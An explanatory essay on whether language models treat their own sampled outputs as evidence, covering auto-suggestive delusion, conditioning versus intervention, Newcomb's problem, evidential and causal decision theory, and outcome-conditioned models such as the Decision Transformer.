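# How language models condition on their own outputs, and whether this makes them behave like evidential decision theorists

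## What does it mean for a language model to treat its own output as evidence?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chat assistants, and agents that write code or search the web, generate text by using these probabilities to pick a piece, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. By the tenth sentence of an answer, the model may have written much of the text it is predicting from.

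Text is evidence about what its author knew. A language model that reads its own text the same way it reads other people's can therefore draw conclusions from a choice it made without any knowledge behind it. Language models also raise a related question that decision theorists have argued about since the 1960s, which is whether an agent should ever choose an action because of what the action would reveal.

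### One token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". These words are the context, meaning all the text the model has when it predicts the next token. From the context, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. In this example, it gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to any other token. A separate and very simple routine, the sampler, then draws one token according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", the program appends "all" to the context and runs the network again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the text.

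Engineers call this autoregressive generation. In mathematical terms it splits the probability of a whole text into a product,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

and draws the tokens from the factors in order, each one given all the tokens before it.

The sampler draws a token at random only after the network has finished its computation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes how the tokens so far determine the model's state, which determines the scores for each possible next token, from which one is then selected. He illustrates this with a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". If nothing random happens up to that point, every run of the game is in the same state after "DONE". Yet when the user asks for the number and the sampler draws at random, one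 run may answer 7 and another 3, so no run had a number of its own before the question. The model may have favoured 7 all along, but the draw selected it in that run, and the network receives the result as part of the context on its next pass.

A language model converts the word "all" into the same list of numbers whether the sampler drew it or a user typed it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which special markers often show where the user's or the assistant's turn begins. These markers show whose turn it is, but not necessarily who wrote the words. Developers can write the start of the assistant's turn themselves, which is called prefilling, and the model continues from there. A very unlikely sentence in the model's own turn might hint that somebody else wrote it, but the format does not mark prefilled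 text.

From here on, an *action* is any output the model produced, such as a single token, a move in a game or a request to a search engine. An *observation* is any part of the context that came from outside the model. When an agent searches the web, its request is an action and the page returned is an observation, and both become tokens in the same context.

Models also differ in what they have learned from. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it by other authors. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on example requests and good answers to them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers itself, and the training makes the answers that earn a reward more probable. A model trained this way has had a chance to learn how reliable its own output is, while a base model has had little or no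 such chance. Developers can use the same base model to make models of each kind. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after their later training, includes the open model OLMo 3, whose developers made an "Instruct" version for conversation, a "Think" version for explicit reasoning, and an "RL-Zero" version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

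### Reading a barometer and setting one

The people who wrote the training text knew things that are not in it. A doctor had examined the patient before she wrote the diagnosis, and a card player had seen her hand before she bid. The patient's condition and the player's cards are *hidden variables*, meaning facts that influenced the writer but are not in the model's input. Because such a fact shaped the words, the words are evidence of it, at least when the writer knew it.

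A barometer shows why the source matters. Suppose the air pressure falls on 30 days in 100. The needle points to "low" on 95% of those days and on 5% of other days. Someone who sees a low needle should raise her probability that the pressure is falling from 0.30 to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 0.89. She is *conditioning*, which means updating on an event as something observed, so that it is also evidence about its causes. This is written P(x | a), the probability of x given a. If she instead pushes the needle to "low" herself, the probability of falling pressure stays at 0.30. This is an *intervention*, written P(x | do(a)), in which an event is set from outside and is evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes. Pushing the needle can still have effects, since a housemate who trusts the dial will take an umbrella in either case.

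Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the operation on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To intervene on an event is to ignore the arrows that lead into it and keep those that lead out. With a hidden variable h that influences both the action a and the outcome x, the two calculations are

P(x | a) = Σ_h P(x | h, a) · P(h | a)

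P(x | do(a)) = Σ_h P(x | h, a) · P(h).

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the last factor, the probability of the hidden variable. Conditioning on the action can change that probability, but intervening on the action does not.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, applies this to models that learn from recordings of experts and then act in the experts' place. It argues that such a model should condition on its observations but treat its own actions as interventions, because it chose them without knowing what the expert knew. A model that conditions on both makes the same mistake as someone who pushes the needle down and then expects rain. This error is known as an *auto-suggestive delusion*.

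The difference disappears for anyone who has already read the true pressure off a second, accurate instrument. The needle then gives them no further information about the weather, whether the air or a finger moved it. In general, A *screens off* B from C when someone who already knows A would learn nothing more about C from learning B.

### Two rules for choosing

The discussion so far concerns what to believe after an action, whereas decision theory concerns which action to take. Two of its rules differ in exactly the factor that separates the formulas above. An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the action with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it, so it maximises Σ_x P(x | a) · u(x), where u(x) is the value of outcome x. An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects are expected to be best, so it maximises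 Σ_x P(x | do(a)) · u(x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, with efficacious acts, which help to produce one.

Evidential and causal decision theory usually recommend the same action, because an action that is evidence of a good outcome usually also helps cause it. Studying, for example, is both evidence that a student will pass an exam and a cause of her passing, so both theories recommend it. They can recommend different actions only in a *Newcomb-like problem*, a decision in which the action is evidence about something it does not cause.

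The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
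|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and value is proportional to money. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

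To apply CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Her choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so p is the same in both calculations. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both.

Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or both. Those who take one box point out that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million. Those who take both reply that the million was already in the box before these people chose. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports taking both by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible. The friend would advise taking both whether the box was full or empty, so the agent hardly needs to hear the advice. The philosopher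 David Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem fails to prove it, partly because other theories also favour one box. In one such theory, functional decision theory, the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, which the predictor may have simulated, gave a different output. So an agent that takes one box, including a language model, need not be following EDT.

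In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. A person who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with a gene in place of the lesion, in which smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the person smokes and 0.2 given that he does not. Under EDT, smoking has a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining has a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so he abstains. Under CDT he smokes, because smoking adds 1 whether or not he has the gene. Many people who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem find abstaining absurd here. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite attracts its hosts to cats and a person decides whether to pet a kitten, because everybody now knows that smoking does cause cancer.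 One reply on behalf of EDT, the *tickle defence*, is that a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

**The prisoner's dilemma against a copy.** Two prisoners, kept apart, each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so an agent following CDT confesses. But if the other prisoner is a perfect copy who is certain to make the same choice, the agent expects one year conditional on silence and five conditional on confession, so an agent following EDT stays silent. Even if the chance of a match is only 80%, silence means 2.4 expected years, against 4 for confession. A near-copy of a human is implausible, but two instances of one language model with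 the same context compute the same distribution, though separate random draws from it can differ.

### Updating on an action and choosing for its news

*Evidential updating* is changing one's beliefs about the world or oneself because of one's own action. *Evidential choice* is preferring an action because taking it would be good news, even if the action causes nothing good. The phrase "evidential reasoning" can cover both, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other.

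A language model's belief can mean just the probability it gives to one continuation over another. An experimenter can then test for updating by altering the model's earlier output and checking whether later probabilities shift. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) did this with 22 open-weight models and found that an earlier yes or no to one question shifted their answers to a different one. No model in that experiment was choosing an output because it would be good news. A model that imitates an expert by sampling each move from the distribution of the expert's moves isn't doing so either, because it never ranks outcomes, though it may be quite wrong about what its last move shows.

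Even a strict follower of CDT updates on her past actions. After taking both boxes, she should expect the opaque one to be empty. Everitt and colleagues observe that every kind of agent they define treats past actions as evidence about the hidden state, but only the evidential kinds treat actions they have not yet taken the same way. This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues, because updating on one's own action is an error only when the action has no connection to the hidden state. The predictor's forecast was connected to the agent's choice, whereas an action that an imitator samples blindly has no connection to what the expert knew.

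A system that chooses evidentially without updating on its choice is more artificial, but it can be simple. For example, a program could store a table of past players of Newcomb's problem, in which those who took one box won $990,000 on average and those who took both won $11,000. The program picks the choice with the higher average and keeps no record of its pick. If someone asks it for the chance that the opaque box holds the million, it gives the share of full boxes among all past players, both before and after it chooses. The averages are conditional expectations, so the program does update in a hypothetical way, but supposing that one will take an action is different from revising a belief after taking it, and the program only does the first.

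A language model could do either, both or neither. An answer of "one box" doesn't settle which, because the model may be repeating a position that many essays in its training text argued for. Why would a model that learned from informed authors treat its own uninformed samples as if they were theirs, and does training on its own output correct the mistake? Do errors in its text lead to more errors, and do its statements change what it later says about itself? What does a model choose in Newcomb's problem or when it faces a copy of itself, and does picking the action with the best predicted outcome already amount to EDT? If a model knows its motives before it acts, as the tickle defence requires, does the action provide any further evidence?

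## Why would a model trained on other people's text misread its own?

Ortega and colleagues explain how auto-suggestive delusions arise with two boxes, then with a gambling machine, and then with text.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes, chosen with equal probability, contains a prize, and the other contains a frog. An expert finds out where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from a long record of such games, but the record lists only which box the expert opened and what was in it. The location of the prize is the hidden variable, θ.

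The model predicts the expert's games as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no idea where the prize is, so it samples a box from its own prediction. Suppose the sampler draws box 1. If the model conditions on this action as it did on the expert's, then

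P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1,

and so P(prize | a = 1) = 1. Had the sampler drawn box 2, the model would have been just as certain about box 2. Intervening leaves the probability of θ at 1/2, which gives

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

This is the right answer, because a random choice finds the prize half the time.

The model then sees what is in the box, o, and updates again. Its belief about θ is now proportional to one of these products:

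Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knows θ would take action a. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, because the expert's choice depends on θ. Intervening removes it when the model acts, because the model's choice does not depend on θ. Intervening keeps P(o | θ, a), so the model still learns from the result. For example, if it finds a frog in box 1, it can infer that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning fails in this case because the model had given the frog a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

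### Several pulls at a gambling machine

Most experts make mistakes, and most tasks allow more than one attempt, so Ortega and colleagues simulate a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine with five levers (arms). The best arm, again called θ, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The imitator knows these probabilities but not which arm is best. It makes twenty pulls, each time sampling from its prediction of what the expert would do next.

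The first pull already shows the problem. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Before the pull, it gave arm 3 a probability of 0.20 of being the best. If it intervenes, only the missing payout counts, and the probability falls to

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If it conditions, it also counts the pull as a sign of the expert's knowledge, and the probability rises to

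(0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

So a failure has made the arm look better. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, while a pull is only three times as likely to fail when the arm is not the best. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best, and each successful pull multiplies those odds by eighteen. With these numbers, the imitator assigns the arm a higher probability of being the best after every pull, whatever the outcome.

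Ortega and colleagues show three runs for each rule, with arm 1 as the best arm. With conditioning, the imitator found arm 1 in one run, settled on arm 2 in another, and in the third pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty, although that arm gave a reward only occasionally. With intervening, it tried several arms in every run and was pulling mostly arm 1 by the end. It was in effect using Thompson sampling, which means picking a possible best arm at random according to its current beliefs and then acting as the expert would if that arm were best.

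These runs use the exact probability model and compute every belief by Bayes' rule, so they do not test a language model or any other model that had to learn from data. Three runs per rule are also too few to estimate how often the imitator gets stuck.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a close variant much more thoroughly in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They ran each imitator for 2,000 steps, averaged the results over 100 trials, and varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The imitator that intervened matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The one that conditioned matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. When it failed, it repeated its first random choice for the whole game, so it was right in only one game in five.

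The boundary is sharp because two effects compete, and over thousands of steps even a slight advantage for one decides the outcome. Each pull of a wrong arm counts as evidence for that arm, and this evidence is stronger when the expert is more reliable. The bad feedback that follows counts against the arm, more strongly the more reliable the feedback is. A less reliable expert is therefore safer to imitate in this respect, and Swamy and colleagues found that the conditioning imitator recovered in more settings as the expert made more mistakes.

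Engineers had seen the same behaviour in self-driving cars, where networks that imitated human drivers tended to keep steering, braking or accelerating as they had a moment before. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and they reproduced it with neural networks that controlled a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slow. A learner that saw the last five time steps could in principle have worked out the target. But when trained only on the expert's recordings, it performed worse than a learner that saw only the present time step. The experiment had only four runs per condition, but the theory predicts this result if the extra information includes the learner's own past actions.

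### From boxes to words

In text, θ stands for whatever the author knew, intended or felt that the words so far do not settle. Suppose a user types a first word, x₁, the model samples the second, x₂, and the user types the third, x₃. To predict the fourth word, the model needs some idea of θ, and here are the two ways to get it:

Conditioning: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

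Intervening: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The factor that disappears is P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the probability that an author who knew θ would have written the second word. A language model learns the probability of the next token directly, without explicitly calculating any of this. But if it has learned well from human text, it predicts as though it had conditioned on every word, because an author wrote every word in its training data.

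Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a certain research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave that name a probability of 0.20, and that people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time. Once "Maxwell" is in the context, a model that conditions on it gives Maxwell a probability of about 0.95 of being the author, although it has learned nothing new about the paper. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps saying the menu has cheeseburgers. A customer corrects it twice, telling it that the menu has tacos, and each time it agrees. When the customer asks again, it goes back to saying cheeseburgers, as if its own earlier statement were as reliable as the customer's.

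A model must condition on its own sampled tokens if its texts are to resemble human texts as a group. If a perfect model writes "Maxwell" and goes on to describe his earlier papers, it has written what somebody confident of the answer might have written, so the text has no fault as an imitation of human writing. Conditioning on sampled tokens becomes an error when somebody takes the text as information about the paper, or when something outside the model responds, as the customer does when he mentions tacos.

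The size of the error also depends on how much the writers knew. Much of the text on the internet comes from people who were guessing, and their words are weak evidence about θ, like the pulls of a careless expert. A model that recognises a passage as guesswork should therefore draw weaker conclusions from it. The two-box game exaggerates the problem because its expert is never wrong.

### When the error disappears

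There is no error if the model can see everything that influenced the expert. In the two-box game, a model that learns where the prize is before it chooses gets the same prediction whether it conditions or intervenes, because once θ is known, the action gives no further evidence about what caused it. Often the observations reveal θ without stating it. When a user pastes in an article and asks who wrote it, the byline identifies the author, and the model's own reply adds no evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference between the two calculations to be small in such cases, but large when the observations are ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

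The model should treat its action as an intervention only if the action really was independent of the hidden variable, given what the model had seen. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) similarly counts an agent's action as an intervention on a variable if the agent's own control signal sets that variable, independently of its usual causes. According to the paper, tool use such as running code should satisfy this condition in many cases. The condition fails in the paper's example of rephrasing a prompt to the same language model, because the process that the agent is reasoning about also carries out the supposed intervention.

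More data of the same kind does not remove the error, because every box in the expert's record contains a prize. A larger model trained on a longer record only becomes more certain that an opened box contains a prize, which is correct when the expert opens the box.

Suppose that in a second game, a magician waits for the player to choose a box and then slips the prize into it. The record would look the same as the first game's, with players choosing each box half the time and always finding a prize. But in the magician's game, a model that chose at random would be right to expect a prize, because its choice would determine θ. Ortega and colleagues make the same point using the causal diagram, where conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction if the arrow ran from the action to θ. The arrow's direction can't be inferred from the record, so it has to be learned from another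 source.

They also consider letting the model choose its own moves while it learns from the recordings. Suppose it opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1. To correct the model's next move, the trainer would need to know what this expert would have done after opening box 2, and the recording doesn't contain that. Another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place in that game. The problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of moves. An expert who knows θ and is present during training could supply the correction. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

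### Is this about causes at all?

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, reads the two-box game differently in a comment on the blog post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*. He sees a change of distribution between training and use. The action always matched the hidden variable during training but is unrelated to it during use, so a rule that worked in training fails. He compares this to someone who has noticed that sick people go to the doctor and healthy people do not. Without checking how he feels, this person stays at home to gain evidence that he is healthy.

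Oesterheld writes X for the hidden variable, A for the action and U for the outcome's utility, or value. In the training data,

P(X, U | A) = P(X | A) · P(U | A, X).

If the model now chooses A without any knowledge of X, the correct distribution for the new situation is

P'(X, U | A) = P(X) · P(U | A, X).

The only change is that P(X) replaces P(X | A), and the result equals P(X, U | do(A)) when X influences both A and U. It again gives 1/2 for the prize. Oesterheld concludes that one can find the right predictor without causal reasoning, which he takes Ortega and colleagues to deny. He also thinks their paper doesn't settle how an agent should choose when its action and the outcome remain connected during use, which is where evidential and causal decision theory disagree.

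Oesterheld's formula is correct and can be derived with ordinary probability, but it requires two pieces of information that the record does not contain. The first is that the model's action will be independent of X, which means that this is the expert's game and not the magician's. The second is what happens when the action and X do not match, which Oesterheld says he assumes. In the two-box game, a wrong box contains a frog, but no frog ever appears in the record. On both readings, then, recordings of experts are not enough by themselves. The readings differ on whether the missing knowledge has to be causal, but a model's predictions are the same either way.

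### Earlier versions of the idea

The argument is older than today's language models. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because the simulation only reflects what she already believes. Then she learns that the source of the real data will respond to her simulation. She now needs the simulated data to interpret the response, but she still must not treat the simulated data as evidence about the source. The paper shows that the correct update leaves out the probability of the simulated data and keeps everything else, which amounts to treating the simulated data as an intervention.

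*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, by Ortega and Braun (2008), turns this into a rule for agents, the Bayesian control rule, in which only observations change the agent's beliefs about its situation. The paper shows that such agents eventually settle on the right behaviour under certain conditions, one of which is that situations that look the same to the agent must call for the same behaviour.

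Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a text generator learns to predict the next word after correct text but later has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything it saw in training. This mismatch became known as exposure bias. It is easy to confuse with auto-suggestive delusion. Esanu (2024), in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, observes that the literature has typically treated the delusion as a case of exposure bias, but she argues that exposure bias does not explain it.

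Exposure bias comes from unfamiliar contexts, so a model that predicted human text perfectly in every context would not have it. But after opening box 1 at random, that model would still be certain that the prize was inside, even though "the expert opened box 1" is a familiar context. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference using DAgger, a training method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner's predictions improve, provided the expert knows nothing that the learner doesn't. When the expert does know more, a better model or more data won't remove the error, so the learner needs corrections like those DAgger provides.

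In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described another related problem, causal confusion. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from recordings of the dashboard and the road may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. The pedestrian is in plain view, but the extra information from the light misleads the network, whereas in auto-suggestive delusion the model is missing information. Swamy and colleagues also separate the two problems, and describe the 2019 work as about the shift between training and use rather than missing information.

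### What experiments have found since

Douglas and colleagues tested for the delusion in a small network similar in kind to a language model. The network learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from a record of experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. Whenever an expert flipped one of those five, that was correct, so a network trained on the record should treat its own guesses as correct too. They measured the delusion by comparing the probability that the network gave to an open padlock with the true probability. The network scored 1.39, where 0 means no delusion, and further training on its own games lowered the score. They designed the game to produce the delusion, so the result shows that a trained network can have it but not how common it is. They left testing full-scale language models for later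 work.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models play a ten-armed bandit in text. They filled the context with a history of random pulls and repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, then chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. They attribute this to pre-training on other people's text and compare it to the copying that engineers see in imitation learning.

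The small model's copying looks like that of the stuck imitator in the bandit simulation, but the model had not produced the history, so the experiment doesn't show how it treats its own choices. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time. A true delusion should persist even in a perfect predictor, so some of the small model's copying was probably poor prediction. Alternatively, the larger model may have inferred from the prompt that no expert had made those pulls.

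*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, replaced a stretch of a human text with 32 generated tokens and then let the human text resume. The fluent generated passage disrupted the prediction of the first human token after it more than random tokens did. One would expect this if a model largely disregards gibberish but takes a fluent sentence as a sign of what the author had in mind. The paper explains that a human author's words have to fit a continuation that depends on what the author knows, whereas a generated token never has to fit what comes next, because the continuation is generated to fit it.

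Other recent experiments create the hidden variable on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as teacher and another as student. The student attempts a mathematics problem, and the teacher, which has the solution in its context, assigns a probability to each of the student's tokens. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, found that giving the teacher the full solution raised the share of problems it solved in eight attempts from 76% to 96%. But students of such teachers scored 56% on a competition where the original model had scored 66%. Some students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, when they had only the question.

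*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, also from 2026, proves that such a student can at best match the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. This is the same sum over a hidden variable as before, and further training cannot close the remaining gap between student and teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that a teacher that has seen the answer stops expressing uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that students can stop expressing uncertainty too as a result.

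The student that mentions "the given solution" had learned to write like an author who knew the answer, so it writes as if it had seen a solution that it has not. This fits the first half of the theory. The experiments did not test the second half, that the model then treats its own words as true. Unfamiliarity with its own text also cannot be the whole explanation, because the student had practised on its own attempts throughout.

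The same division helps with hallucination, in which a language model states falsehoods fluently and confidently. Ortega and colleagues present their theory as explaining why models draw wrong conclusions from their own text, and others have extended it to hallucination in general. Oesterheld finds the idea very interesting but isn't sure he believes it, and says it would need more evidence than the paper provides. There are also competing explanations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at some minimum rate about certain kinds of facts, and work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts made it less reliable about old ones. Neither explanation requires the model to read its own output. If a model names Maxwell as the author of a paper and goes on to describe his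 career, auto-suggestive delusion could explain the description but not the name, which the model guessed before it had any output to misread.

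## Is choosing the action with the best predicted outcome evidential?

A model that draws a false conclusion from its own action, as in the two-box game, has not chosen the action for what it would be evidence of. Engineers who use a predictive model to choose actions commonly do so in one of two ways. A program can use the model to predict how things usually turn out after each available action, then pick the action with the best predicted outcome. Alternatively, it can condition the model on a good outcome and have it predict which action came before. The two methods can lead to different choices, and only the first, which compares the actions, follows evidential decision theory.

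### Comparing actions by their predicted outcomes

A program that compares actions computes E[U | a], the expected value of the outcome given action a, for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. This rule defines EDT, so the program follows EDT whether or not its designers had decision theory in mind. Whether it ever does anything a causal decision theorist would object to depends on where the model's probabilities came from.

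In the kitten problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Everitt and colleagues suppose that half of all people have the parasite, and that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people will pet a kitten. Petting has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. A model trained on records of such people gives the same probabilities as in the smoking example, so the program calculates an expected utility of −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, and chooses not to pet the kitten.

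Suppose instead that the records come from an experiment in which a coin toss decided who petted the kitten. Half of each group is infected, so the program predicts −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, and it pets the kitten. The same program follows EDT with either set of records. But in the experiment, petting is not evidence of infection, because the coin toss decided it. Conditioning and intervening therefore give the same probabilities, and CDT also recommends petting.

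A designer who wants a causal agent needs more than a better predictor. Everitt and colleagues show that any model with a hidden variable can be rewritten to treat that variable as part of the environment's general randomness, without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. An evidential agent makes the same choices with either model, but a causal agent may not, because without the hidden variable it treats every correlation as an effect of its action. A predictor learns only from these sequences, so it supplies everything an evidential agent needs, but not the information a causal agent needs about which variables influenced the actions. The record of the two-box game also lacked causal information, because it could not show whether the prize was there before the player chose.

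### Assuming a good outcome and asking what came before

Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It learns from recordings of games or robot movements, in which each step is labelled with the total reward collected from then on. The model learns to predict the player's action from the situation and this label. To use the model, an engineer sets the label to a high reward, and the program carries out the action the model predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the idea to 2019 proposals by Schmidhuber and by Kumar and colleagues, and say that it became popular because it is simple and did well on standard tests. Douglas and colleagues point out that Korbak and colleagues steered language models in a similar way in 2023, by putting reward signals into the training text.

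Bayes' rule shows what such a model computes. If g is the good outcome, then

P(a | g) = P(g | a) · P(a) / P(g).

The factor P(g | a) is the news value of the action, or how likely the good outcome is given that someone takes it. An evidential agent that cared only about g would rank actions by this factor alone. But the formula also contains P(a), how often the people in the recordings took the action, so a common action with a modest chance of success can get a higher probability than a rare action with an excellent one. The model also samples from the resulting distribution, so even if all actions were equally common, it would sometimes take one with a lower P(g | a).

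Newcomb's problem shows the difference between comparing expected values and conditioning on a good outcome. Suppose that 1,000 people have played, that 100 took one box and 900 took both, and that the predictor was right about 80% of each group. The opaque box was then full for 80 of those who took one box and for 180 of those who took both. A program that compares expected values calculates $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so it always takes one box. An outcome-conditioned model, conditioned on the opaque box being full, takes one box with a probability of 80/260, or about 31%. If half of the recorded players had taken one box, this probability would rise to 80%, although the expected value of each choice would be the same.

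The choice also depends on which outcome the engineer asks for. If she asks for $1,001,000, the model always takes both boxes, because only people who took both ever won that amount. If the predictor forecasts the model as well as it forecast the people, the model will usually get $1,000. So the same model can appear to follow EDT or CDT, depending on the amount in its input.

An outcome-conditioned model is still partly evidential. If it learned from records of ordinary people and kittens, and an engineer asks it for a healthy life, it pets the kitten only 20% of the time, although petting has no effect on health. This is because P(a | g) depends on both the correlation that misleads an evidential agent in this problem and the frequency of each action.

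### Luck mistaken for skill

An outcome-conditioned model has a further weakness in any environment with randomness. Paster and colleagues illustrate it with a game that has three options. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of these gives a reward of 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. The recorded players chose among the three at random.

Suppose an engineer asks the model for a reward of 1. Among the recordings with that reward, two-thirds of the players took the safe option and one-third took the gamble, because the safe option pays 1 twice as often. The model therefore gambles in one game out of three, and its average reward is

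2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The recordings labelled with a reward of 1 include all the gambles that paid 1 and none of the gambles that lost. A model that learns from them treats the winning gambles as examples of how to earn 1. More recordings would not help, because they would contain the same proportions. A program that compares E[U | a] avoids this mistake because it averages over both wins and losses, which gives 1 for the safe option and −2.5 for the gamble.

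Paster and colleagues prove when the method is reliable. With unlimited data, a model that conditions on a goal will consistently reach it if and only if

P(s | h) = P(s | h, g),

where s is the next situation and h is everything that has happened so far, including the last action. In other words, learning that the player reached the goal must tell us nothing about how the environment's random events turned out. A game without randomness always meets this condition. Most of the standard tests at the time had little or no randomness, which according to Paster and colleagues is why the problem had gone largely unnoticed.

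They then tested trained models. In the gambling game, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, where 1 was possible. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which a new tile appears at random after each move, it won 57% of games at best. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all five million steps made no difference. Each figure comes from three training runs, but the results agree with the theory, which also predicts that more data will not help.

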